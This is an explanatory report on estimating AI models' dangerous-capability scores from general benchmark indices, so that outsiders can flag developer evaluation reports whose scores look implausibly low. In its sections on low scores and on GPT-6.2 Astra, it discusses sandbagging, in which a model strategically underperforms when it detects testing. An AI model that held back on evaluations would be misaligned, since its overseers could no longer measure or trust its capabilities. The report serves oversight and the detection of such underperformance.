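# Predicting dangerous-capability scores from general capability to flag anomalous AI evaluation reports

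## What is being compared, and why?

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as guiding a novice towards a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests on their own systems and publish the results. They and many outsiders also test the same models on general benchmarks, which cover ordinary skills such as mathematics, programming and answering science questions. If the two kinds of score rise together closely enough, an outsider could estimate a model's dangerous-capability score from its general scores, and question a developer that reports a much lower one. The usefulness of this check depends on how closely the scores are related and how many innocent explanations a low score can have.

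### The tests and what depends on them

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls these tests frontier capability assessments and says they aim to find out whether a model has capabilities that could raise the risk of severe harm, especially to national security. Most concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, or AI research that a model carries out on its own. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it.

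*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls a skill dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on somebody's path to causing harm. Nobody can safely test that directly, so testers use proxies. OpenAI's biology tests, for example, use questions about each stage of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. The gap between proxy and harm can be large. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work itself. Comparing a reported score with an expected one doesn't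 narrow this gap, because both are scores on the same proxy.

Companies still do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026, though government institutes and specialist firms also test some models. The results appear mainly in system cards, which developers publish alongside a new model to describe its testing and safeguards. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they use such results to argue how dangerous a model is.

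How a developer responds to a score depends on its safety framework, a policy that states which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do once a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical. It has committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

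Early in this process, every model that the framework covers goes through a suite of automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has fixed in advance as a sign that the model may be dangerous. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action, or it may order a deeper investigation with human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, so these details may change. Other developers have their own frameworks, with different thresholds.

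A developer has a commercial interest in a low score because a high one can require expensive safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that placing the model GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity required stronger safeguards during development and before release. Constantin puts the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A commercial interest is not evidence of misconduct, and in this case OpenAI published the finding itself despite the expense.

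### Why a low score is ambiguous

A model's score depends partly on how people test it. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get the model to show its full ability. It includes the wording of the prompts, the tools supplied, the number of attempts allowed, the amount of text the model may produce while working (its token budget), and sometimes further training. On a cyber task, one tester might ask for a single written answer, while another might give the same model a command line, a day of computing time and twenty tries. The software that supplies the tools and manages the attempts is called the harness, or scaffolding, and a poor one can lower a capable model's score.

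Developers also train their models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines a test question fails it for reasons unrelated to ability. OpenAI therefore commits to testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the most capable settings and the best scaffolding available. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists proper elicitation and consistent protocols across models among the things that make a finding valid.

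Under-elicitation is testing that leaves a model's score well below what it could reach. It can happen by accident, such as when a tool in the harness is broken and nobody reads the transcripts. Developers may also under-elicit to save money on long runs and repeated attempts, or because they want a low score. Even how a developer counts attempts can change the score a great deal. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Google DeepMind's score on one test of AI research ability went from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company gave the model several attempts.

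Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. The word usually refers to the model's behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, uses it for a model that strategically underperforms in evaluations. A developer can also sandbag by testing its model weakly on purpose. These two kinds of sandbagging need different remedies, because a model may hold back even when its developer is trying its best.

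Success on a test is therefore stronger evidence than failure. When a model completes a task, the tester knows that it can. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound for this reason, and OpenAI says much the same of its own results. When a model fails, either it lacks the ability or the test was too weak to bring it out, and the score alone doesn't show which. Outsiders mostly can't see the details that might, a problem criticized in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*.

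The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, contains a real example. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reads OpenAI's biology results as showing very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, with a slight decline on the tests for the High level and a small net gain on those for Critical. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio, another outside evaluator, found both improvements and regressions, while two experts judged the model weak at thinking up threats. The blogger's best guess is that the model detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, but the evaluators may have measured different skills. The card also gives a general capability index for the model, a single number estimated from its scores on many benchmarks, but a reader still cannot tell what biology scores to expect from a model at that level.

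### The four-step check

The check would supply that missing figure. It runs as follows.

1. Estimate the model's general capability as one number. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes such an index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a developer's own benchmark results can feed a similar one.
2. Predict the model's score on the dangerous-capability test. This takes a set of other models with known scores on both measures, preferably models whose testers tried hard. A curve through those points gives the expected score for any level of general capability, with a margin of error.
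3. Compare the expected score with the one in the developer's report.
4. Follow up large shortfalls. If the reported score lies further below the prediction than ordinary scatter would explain, flag the report: ask the developer how it ran the test and, if the answer leaves the matter open, have somebody run the test again.

Financial auditors do something similar when they estimate what the figures in the accounts should be and query those that differ from the estimates.

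Suppose two developers release models A and B, which both score 148 on the same general capability index. On a cyber test of 100 tasks, properly tested models near that level have mostly solved between 45 and 75, and the expected score is 60. A's developer reports that it solved 63 tasks, while B's developer reports 22. Both developers treat a score of 50 as a sign that a model may be dangerous, so A is examined more closely and B may not be.

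A's result needs no explanation. B's is 38 points below the expected score and far outside the usual range, so a reader flags it and writes to the developer. B may have had only one attempt at each task and no command line, and may solve 58 with ten attempts and proper tools. In that case, the release rested on a bad measurement. It is also possible that the developer removed material about software exploits from the training data, and that B solves about 24 however hard anyone tries. The developer would then have done nothing wrong, and B would be less dangerous than its general ability suggests. The reported score of 22 is consistent with both explanations, so the flag is only a reason to ask the developer.

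### Earlier versions of the idea

At least one published template already uses general capability as partial evidence of safety. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* for developers whose models trail the leading ones. Such a developer may regard its model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk if the model meets three conditions. It must be less capable overall than the frontier models of some past date, such as early 2024; score substantially lower than those models, and than human experts, on cheap tests of the capabilities of concern; and have had no special training on chemical or biological data. METR therefore does not infer dangerous capability from general capability alone. It includes the condition about training data because specialised training can make a model more dangerous than its general capability suggests.

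A 2024 forum post, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, comes closer to the four-step check. It collects good practice for developers' testing teams, and tentatively suggests that the team running the specialised tests also run general benchmarks such as SWE-bench, then a standard test of software engineering. Good scores there are evidence that the team's prompts and scaffolding are also good on the specialised tests. SWE-bench suits this purpose because outsiders have already run it with their own scaffolding, which gives a baseline. A developer could therefore show that its scaffolding works without revealing it.

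This would catch a team that cannot build a decent harness, but not one that works hard on SWE-bench, where a high score helps to sell the model, and then spends an afternoon on the biology questions. It also doesn't estimate what the biology score should have been, though the same post describes the beginnings of a way to do so. It recommends running each dangerous-capability test on smaller models first and forecasting the larger model's score from its effective training compute, meaning the computation used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. It also expresses the hope that researchers will find patterns across tests, so that a low score on an easy test would put an upper limit on the expected score on a hard one.

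The post's other remedy for under-elicitation is a safety buffer, in which the developer sets its threshold low enough that even a weakly tested model would cross it before becoming dangerous. The size of the buffer is hard to choose because, as the post says, the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and unpredictable. An expected score could show which reports are likely to contain a large gap, though it would not measure the gap itself. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* applies similar reasoning to sandbagging by models, which might appear as a departure from earlier scaling trends, but it also says the trends may be too unpredictable for a departure to mean much.

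As of November 2026, no organisation appears to run all four steps on developers' published reports, but outside scrutiny is growing in other forms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a programme in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the start-up Gray Swan tracks 17 indicators of risk across many developers' models. Gray Swan does this with its own tests rather than by checking the numbers that developers report.

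Poor reporting may be one obstacle. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Her main concern is the loss of human control over AI, a risk for which there are no settled methods of measurement. Dangerous-capability scores are easier to check because they are numbers, but the third step works only if the developer names the test and describes the conditions well enough for an outsider to find comparable results from other models.

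## How closely do dangerous-capability scores follow general capability?

The four-step check works only if its second step can predict a dangerous-capability score from a general one. The evidence that it can is strongest for multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, where the two scores rank models in nearly the same order. There is less evidence for tests in which a model has to carry out a task, and most of it is indirect. The relation between the scores also looks weaker when the models being compared are about equally capable, as they usually are when a leading developer publishes a report.

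### Hazardous knowledge

The best-known figures are a by-product of *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether benchmarks meant to measure AI safety do so, or whether their scores just rise as models become more capable. The analysis required one number for each model's general capability.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have not yet had the extra training that makes a chat assistant. All were open-weight models, meaning their developers had published the parameters. The scores came from 12 general benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many school and university subjects), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and MATH (harder mathematics). They rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread so that none would dominate. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds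 the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differ most. That sum is a model's capability score. Among chat models, it ranged from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The capability score accounted for 71% of the variation in benchmark scores among chat models and 78% among base models.

The next step was to compare the capability score with each safety benchmark using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. The correlation is 1 if both measures rank the models identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one ranking reverses the other.

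One of the safety benchmarks was WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues wanted a higher score to mean a safer model on every benchmark, so they gave a model a lower safety score the more WMDP questions it answered correctly. Their paper therefore reports strongly negative correlations with general capability, such as −0.875 for biology among chat models. Reversing the sign gives the correlation between general capability and hazardous knowledge, which is strongly positive in all three subjects.

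| WMDP subject | Correlation with capability, 26 chat models | Correlation with capability, 27 base models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.925 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.908 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.884 |

These correlations are high. Ren and colleagues compare them with the correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission exams with much the same purpose. MMLU correlates with the capability score at only 0.83 among chat models and MATH at 0.62, although that score includes both of them and not WMDP. For the models of 2024, a test of dangerous biology therefore measured almost the same thing as a test of general capability. This is probably because WMDP has the same format as MMLU and also rewards recall of specialist facts.

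Newer models show a similar pattern. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on 3,773 four-choice questions in chemistry and biology. Most covered ordinary science, while 304 dealt specifically with hazards. The models ranked in almost the same order on those 304 questions as on the whole set, with a correlation of 0.93. The leader changed from GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but by a margin smaller than the sampling error. Because 265 of the 304 questions were about chemistry, the result supports predictions for chemistry more strongly than for biology.

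Some tests in hazardous fields do not closely follow general capability. Ren and colleagues also ran CyberSecEval 2, a suite of cybersecurity tests, and found correlations between safety and capability ranging from −0.86 to +0.40 among chat models. The +0.40 comes from a part of the suite that measures how often a model responds safely to attack-related requests. A model can do well there by refusing, so its score reflects its refusal training as well as its ability. General capability can predict a test score only if the testers have prevented refusals from affecting it.

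The WMDP figures are also dated in the models they cover. The chat models had between half a billion and 180 billion parameters, and the weakest were far less capable than any model for which a developer would now write a risk report. Ren and colleagues mostly left out closed models for technical reasons. When they recalculated the capability scores with OpenAI's GPT-4o included, it scored clearly higher than every open-weight model in the set. The correlations therefore describe models with a wide range of mostly modest capabilities, while a flag would usually concern one of the most capable models.

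### Agreement among general benchmarks

More recent data come from Epoch AI, which compared 17 general benchmarks (15 by the count in its description of the method), chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in another category nearly as well as on one in the same category.

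The ECI correlates more closely with these benchmarks, at a median of 0.90, though the values range from 0.46 to 0.96. Part of this correlation is automatic because each benchmark is used to calculate the index, so a dangerous-capability test outside the index would probably have a correlation below 0.90. It might still exceed the 0.68 between single benchmarks from different categories, since an index built from many tests averages out the quirks of each.

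Epoch AI warns that these numbers rest on few models per pair of benchmarks, not chosen at random, and that they depend heavily on the range of models covered. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, has values for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models released six years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover such a long period correlate highly with each other. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and two benchmarks can easily rank models differently over so short a period. In its newsletter, Epoch AI adds that the long time span helps explain the high correlation between METR's time horizon and FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, even though current models do differ on them.

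### Why the correlation shrinks among similar models

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. To see how large it can be, suppose that general capability and the score on a dangerous-capability test correlate at 0.90 across all models, and that the test scores have a variance of 1. Capability then accounts for 0.81 of the variance, the square of the correlation, and the remaining 0.19 is scatter.

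Now keep only the leading models, and suppose that their capability spreads a third as widely as that of the whole field. Variance goes with the square of the spread, so the part due to capability shrinks to a ninth, from 0.81 to 0.09. The scatter stays at 0.19. Capability now accounts for 0.09 out of 0.28, or about 32% of the variance, and the square root of that share is the new correlation, 0.57. In general, if *r* is the correlation over all models and *u* is the ratio of the narrower spread to the wider one, the correlation in the narrower group is

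*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

In this example, each model lies as far from its predicted score as before, and only the differences in capability have become smaller. The correlation of 0.57 among leading models is therefore no reason to abandon the check. A correlation of 0.90 doesn't guarantee precise predictions either, because the check depends on the scatter in points, which a correlation alone doesn't give. The table shows this scatter for an imaginary test on which the scores of all models have a standard deviation of 25 points.

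| Correlation over all models | Typical distance from the predicted score | Correlation if capability spreads a third as widely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8 points | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 11 points | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 15 points | 0.41 |
| 0.73 | 17 points | 0.34 |

The arithmetic assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter everywhere, and it strictly applies only to the ordinary correlation coefficient, not the rank version. About 95% of models would then fall within twice the typical distance from their predicted scores. With a correlation of 0.90, a properly tested model would usually score within 22 points of its prediction, so the imaginary developer B, whose model solved 22 tasks instead of the expected 60, would stand out clearly. With a correlation of 0.73, the range widens to 34 points either way, and B would fall only just outside it. At either correlation, a shortfall of 15 or 20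 points would look like ordinary scatter, even though it could easily decide whether a model crosses a safety threshold.

Correlations in real data also shrink once researchers remove the effect of a variable that differs widely between models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed a large leaderboard of open models and argued that the dominant factor in their scores is largely a stand-in for model size. Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?* that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size.

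Zhu did something comparable for recent models, using release date in place of size. He used a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard whose operator runs every model in the same harness. The analysis covered 96 model configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, that had scores on all 12 of his benchmarks. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. Zhu extracted three underlying factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, or 59.6% after he adjusted every score for release date. The size of that drop is very uncertain, with an interval that includes zero. But a large common factor remained after the adjustment, so newer models beating older ones doesn't fully explain the agreement among benchmarks.

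### What a single number leaves out

Some of the scatter follows a pattern by company. If it were all noise, a model that scored lower than predicted on one test would be no more likely than any other to do so on the next.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They acknowledge that one number cannot capture everything a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. They fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, then compared each actual score with the fitted one. On average, the fit accounted for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Both figures somewhat overstate how well the model would predict new scores, because they were calculated on the same scores used to fit it.

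On the software test SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted from its general capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that combine text and images.

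Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns in the whole dataset at once, using principal component analysis as *Safetywashing* does. The first component gives positive weight to every benchmark and accounts for about half of the variance. The second, which is uncorrelated with the first by construction, gives positive weight to tests of office work and computer use, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weight to tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude. The five that score lowest are all from OpenAI (GPT-5, o4-mini and three versions of GPT-4o, including the mini model). The component is only slightly stronger than random data would produce, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, so the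 pattern is suggestive at best.

If the pattern is real, though, it affects which reports get flagged. Most demanding cyber tests require a model to work through a long task with tools. If Claude models regularly score above a general prediction on such tasks and OpenAI's models regularly score below it, a single curve fitted to all models would flag OpenAI's cyber reports more often than Anthropic's, even if both companies tested equally hard.

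Models from the same company may also share strengths and weaknesses in hazardous fields. In Jin and colleagues' data, all three DeepSeek models had higher estimated ability in biology than in chemistry, while three of the four Claude models had the reverse. Chemistry scores predicted from general capability could therefore be too high for one company and too low for another. The data cover only twelve models, which is too few to establish that companies differ in this way.

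The company profiles bear on a disagreement about why benchmark scores move together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it gets better scores everywhere. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for all of that work. Benchmark data look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the heavy investment in specialised training data as stronger evidence.

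In the deep world, a low dangerous-capability score from a model with high general ability would be suspicious, since the model ought to be good at virology too. In the contingent world, the developer might never have paid to train the model in virology. Few customers ask for help with pathogens, and some developers deliberately keep such material out of training, so scores on these tests may be among the first to depart from the general trend. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, with no leakage into the training data, and checking whether its scores follow the common factor. A well-guarded test of hazardous skills comes close to this. The high WMDP correlations of 2024 point towards the deep world, but they were measured on models whose abilities came more from broad internet text than from training on particular tasks.

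Predictions could use more than one measure of general capability. Researchers have extended the ECI's method to estimate four skills per model, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out on its own) and older question-answering tests. The biology and chemistry parts of WMDP fall under scientific knowledge, together with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This suggests predicting biology exam scores from the science skill and cyber exercise scores from the agentic one. The four-skill version predicted held-out scores better than the single index. But 94% of model-benchmark pairs had no score, and the researchers got consistent skill estimates only after adding assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last.

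### Small samples

Public results on dangerous-capability tests often exist for only a dozen or so models, and correlations from so few are unreliable. In *FUSE*, Jin and colleagues measured the knowledge of 12 models and how well each resisted repeated attempts to extract harmful content. The two measures correlated at 0.557, with a 95% interval from 0.022 to 0.875, so the true relation could be almost absent or very strong. With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

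In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that correlations in their early results weakened or disappeared as they added models. They ran four tests of how safely AI agents behave on up to 22 models. One test, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. For the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether an agent completes harmful tasks, was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 with 18. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven of those 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

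Their tests measure behaviour rather than dangerous ability, so there was little reason to expect a close relation with general capability. The instability is still a reason for caution when fitting a prediction to a handful of models, and it has two further causes that would also affect such a prediction. First, models from one developer resemble each other, so 18 models carry less information than 18 independent cases. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which single developer was removed from the comparison. Second, the correlations depend on the scoring rule. When Wang and colleagues gave equal credit for recognising safe and unsafe records, the correlation of R-Judge with MMLU over the same 20 models was 0.71 instead of 0.16.

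Small samples can also make a prediction look more accurate than it is. Ho and colleagues tried to predict METR's time horizon from individual benchmarks, and FrontierMath scores appeared to account for 97% of the variation. Only about ten models had both scores, and Ho and colleagues caution that very high correlations are easy to get with so few models.

### From exam questions to practical tasks

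Developers and outside evaluators increasingly use tests that require more than recall. The best known in biology is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the VCT's questions concern problems with complex laboratory protocols, often include images and draw on practical knowledge that is hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

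General capability and VCT scores have risen together over the years. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, on eight biology benchmarks. The best score on the text-only part of VCT rose more than fourfold in that time, and OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as the experts. The correlation between general capability and VCT scores across those 27 models would almost certainly be high. But the models span more than two years of very fast improvement, and because of range restriction, we could infer little from that correlation about two models of the same generation.

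Models of the same generation can rank differently on different biology tests. One pre-release model got the highest VCT score SecureBio had yet recorded, but Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 did better on two other SecureBio tests, in human pathology and molecular biology, after a correction for refusals. Those two models refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions in these sets, so their uncorrected scores would give a very different ranking. Anyone who computes an expected score for "biology" would have to specify the test and how the testers counted refusals.

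Agentic tests move further from the exam format. ABC-Bench, described in SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, has three: designing DNA fragments that assemble correctly, writing code for a laboratory robot, and redesigning fragments to evade DNA manufacturers' screening. Leading models were near-perfect on the first two, for which published protocols exist. They did worse on screening evasion, which has no published method, although every model beat the median of a group of biologists with doctorates. SecureBio concludes that models apply established methods well but are weaker at tasks that call for creativity. If so, a general index made up mostly of well-documented problems may predict performance on the routine parts of a biological task better than on the inventive parts, which are arguably more worrying.

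SecureBio also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. An OpenAI model wrote the code, while a human assistant supplied photographs and passed on error messages. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. This result is some evidence that success on the test carries over to physical work, at least for one step and one model. It doesn't show whether general capability predicts the score, because ABC-Bench compares models with biologists.

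Ordinary agentic tasks provide the closest numerical evidence on that point. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their general capability estimate to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models, and tested it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation. Most single benchmarks predicted the time horizon less well. GPQA accounted for 75%, the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, even though it also tests practical software work. The 85% figure is optimistic for current models because the METR data cover a long time span, which Epoch AI warns about.

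Zhu's data cover a narrower and more recent field. He held out four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work, one at a time, and predicted each from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the held-out ones. Using three factors instead raised this to 81% and reduced the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations, or from about 12 points to 11 on the imaginary test with a standard deviation of 25. The extra factors helped only with linear methods. Methods based on decision trees fitted less well and predicted better with the single average. Zhu left the other three work benchmarks among the predictors, which made the task easier than predicting an agentic test from exams alone.

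The result is weaker for that harder task. Wang and colleagues combined MMLU and GPQA into one measure of knowledge and compared it with success on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests over several turns. Across 20 models the correlation was 0.60, or about 36% of the variation. This is only loosely comparable with Zhu's 77%, because the models and methods differ, but the gap suggests that an index meant to predict the performance of cyber or laboratory agents should include agentic tasks.

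The same may hold for a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into, depending on how much it has in common with ordinary software work. Much of the work is the same, including reading unfamiliar code, using a command line and recovering from mistakes over many steps. But a cyber range also tests knowledge of exploits, which developers can add to or hold back without much effect on the other skills.

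Better data for a direct estimate are starting to appear in biology. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many questions in existing tests no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks with a theoretical link to real-world risk. A correlation based on whole-test scores can hide this, because the easy questions add nothing to the comparison between current models. SecureBio now publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines more than a dozen measures using the same method as the ECI. It covers models from nine companies over more than three years. Plotting this index against the ECI, for all models and then for a single year's models, would show how much of the correlation remains among models from the same year, and whether some companies' models consistently lie above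 or below the line.

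## How is an expected score calculated?

Flagging an anomalous result requires a predicted score for one model on one test, whereas a correlation only measures how closely two rankings agree. The most developed public method for predicting this score is the one behind the ECI. It puts AI models and tests on a single scale and calculates the expected score from the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty.

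### Capability, difficulty and slope

Ho and colleagues describe each model by one number and each benchmark by two. In their equation, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)).

*C* is the model's capability, and *D* and *α* are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work similarly, since players and puzzles can both be rated on the same scale.

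A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, two units above it 88%, and three units above it 95%. Each further unit adds less because the score is approaching its maximum. The slope is steeper when the tasks are about equally hard than when they range from easy to hard, because models then go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them over a small range of capability.

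The curve becomes a straight line when the score is written as a logit, the logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)) = *α*(*C* − *D*).

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% a logit of 1, and 27% a logit of −1.

The equation closely resembles those of item response theory (IRT), which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty from right and wrong answers. Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's overall score instead, because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions.

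### Fitting the numbers

Ho and colleagues estimated *C*, *D* and *α* from their 1,324 benchmark scores, because none of the three can be observed directly. They dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because the scale depends on different models having taken some of the same tests. If one model has taken only easy tests and another only hard ones, the two can be compared through other models that have taken both kinds.

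Every capability and difficulty starts at 0, and every slope starts at 1. A program calculates the 1,324 expected scores from these values, then adjusts the values to minimize the sum of the squared differences between expected and actual scores (a least-squares fit). Ho and colleagues also added a small penalty for large values, which discourages extreme estimates where data are thin.

The scores alone do not determine the scale of *C* and *D*. Adding 5 to every *C* and *D* does not change the differences between them, so every expected score stays the same. Doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every slope also leaves the expected scores the same. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, a commonsense reasoning test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort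 has 2.65.

The ECI uses the same equation with newer data and different fixed points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI only gives values to models with at least four benchmark scores. Each update refits all the data together, so a model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. OpenAI's o3 was at about 144 in an early edition, which listed its reasoning settings separately, and at 147 in a later one. Anyone calculating an expected score should therefore take all the ECI values from the same edition.

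The check might cover reports from Google DeepMind, which funded the paper by Ho and colleagues and employs two of its authors. Epoch AI says it holds full rights over the index. It publishes the code, so outsiders can recalculate the values.

### How accurate the equation is

The accuracy figures of 71% and 81% given earlier are for scores that were also used to fit the curves. Ho and colleagues also ran a ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the scores into ten parts, fit the equation to nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this for each part. The R², or share of variation explained, was 0.86, and the mean squared error was 0.0098, a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

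That R² overstates how accurate the predictions are, because it covers all the benchmarks at once and so partly reflects that some are harder than others. The error of 10 points is more useful here. Cross-validation resembles the four-step check, since it predicts a model's score on a test from the same model's other scores and from other models' scores on that test. The exact shape of the curve seems to matter little, as a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% predicted about as well.

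None of these results is an out-of-sample test on dangerous capabilities. The R² of 0.85 against METR's time horizons does come from models left out of that fit, but it concerns software tasks. Of the 38 benchmarks, only Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, measures a dangerous capability, and most of its scores were near the bottom of the scale. Low scores are easy to predict, so predicting them well is little evidence of how the method would do once models start to succeed.

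### Predicting from several numbers

Another method keeps more than one number for each model. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 base models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis to reduce these scores to three numbers per model, which together accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, a general capability score, accounted for nearly 80%. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mostly programming.

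To predict a harder task, Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-curve to a weighted sum of the three components. In most of their fits, the equation amounted to

expected score = σ(*β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃ + *a*),

where *S*₁ to *S*₃ are the model's components and the program estimates the weights *β* and the constant *a* separately for each task. A task that depends on programming can therefore give programming more weight. This happened with two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, for which the fitted weights gave programming a large role.

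Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones, as a check on a new frontier model must also do. On the agent tasks, they held out the best tenth of the models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 for AgentBench, GPT-4 for AgentBoard), and the predictions came close to the actual scores. On two language tasks where small models do little better than chance, they predicted the scores of 30 larger models from those of 47 smaller ones. In May 2024, they also published predictions for models that did not yet exist. When they checked four months later, the predictions had held up well on 20 new models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

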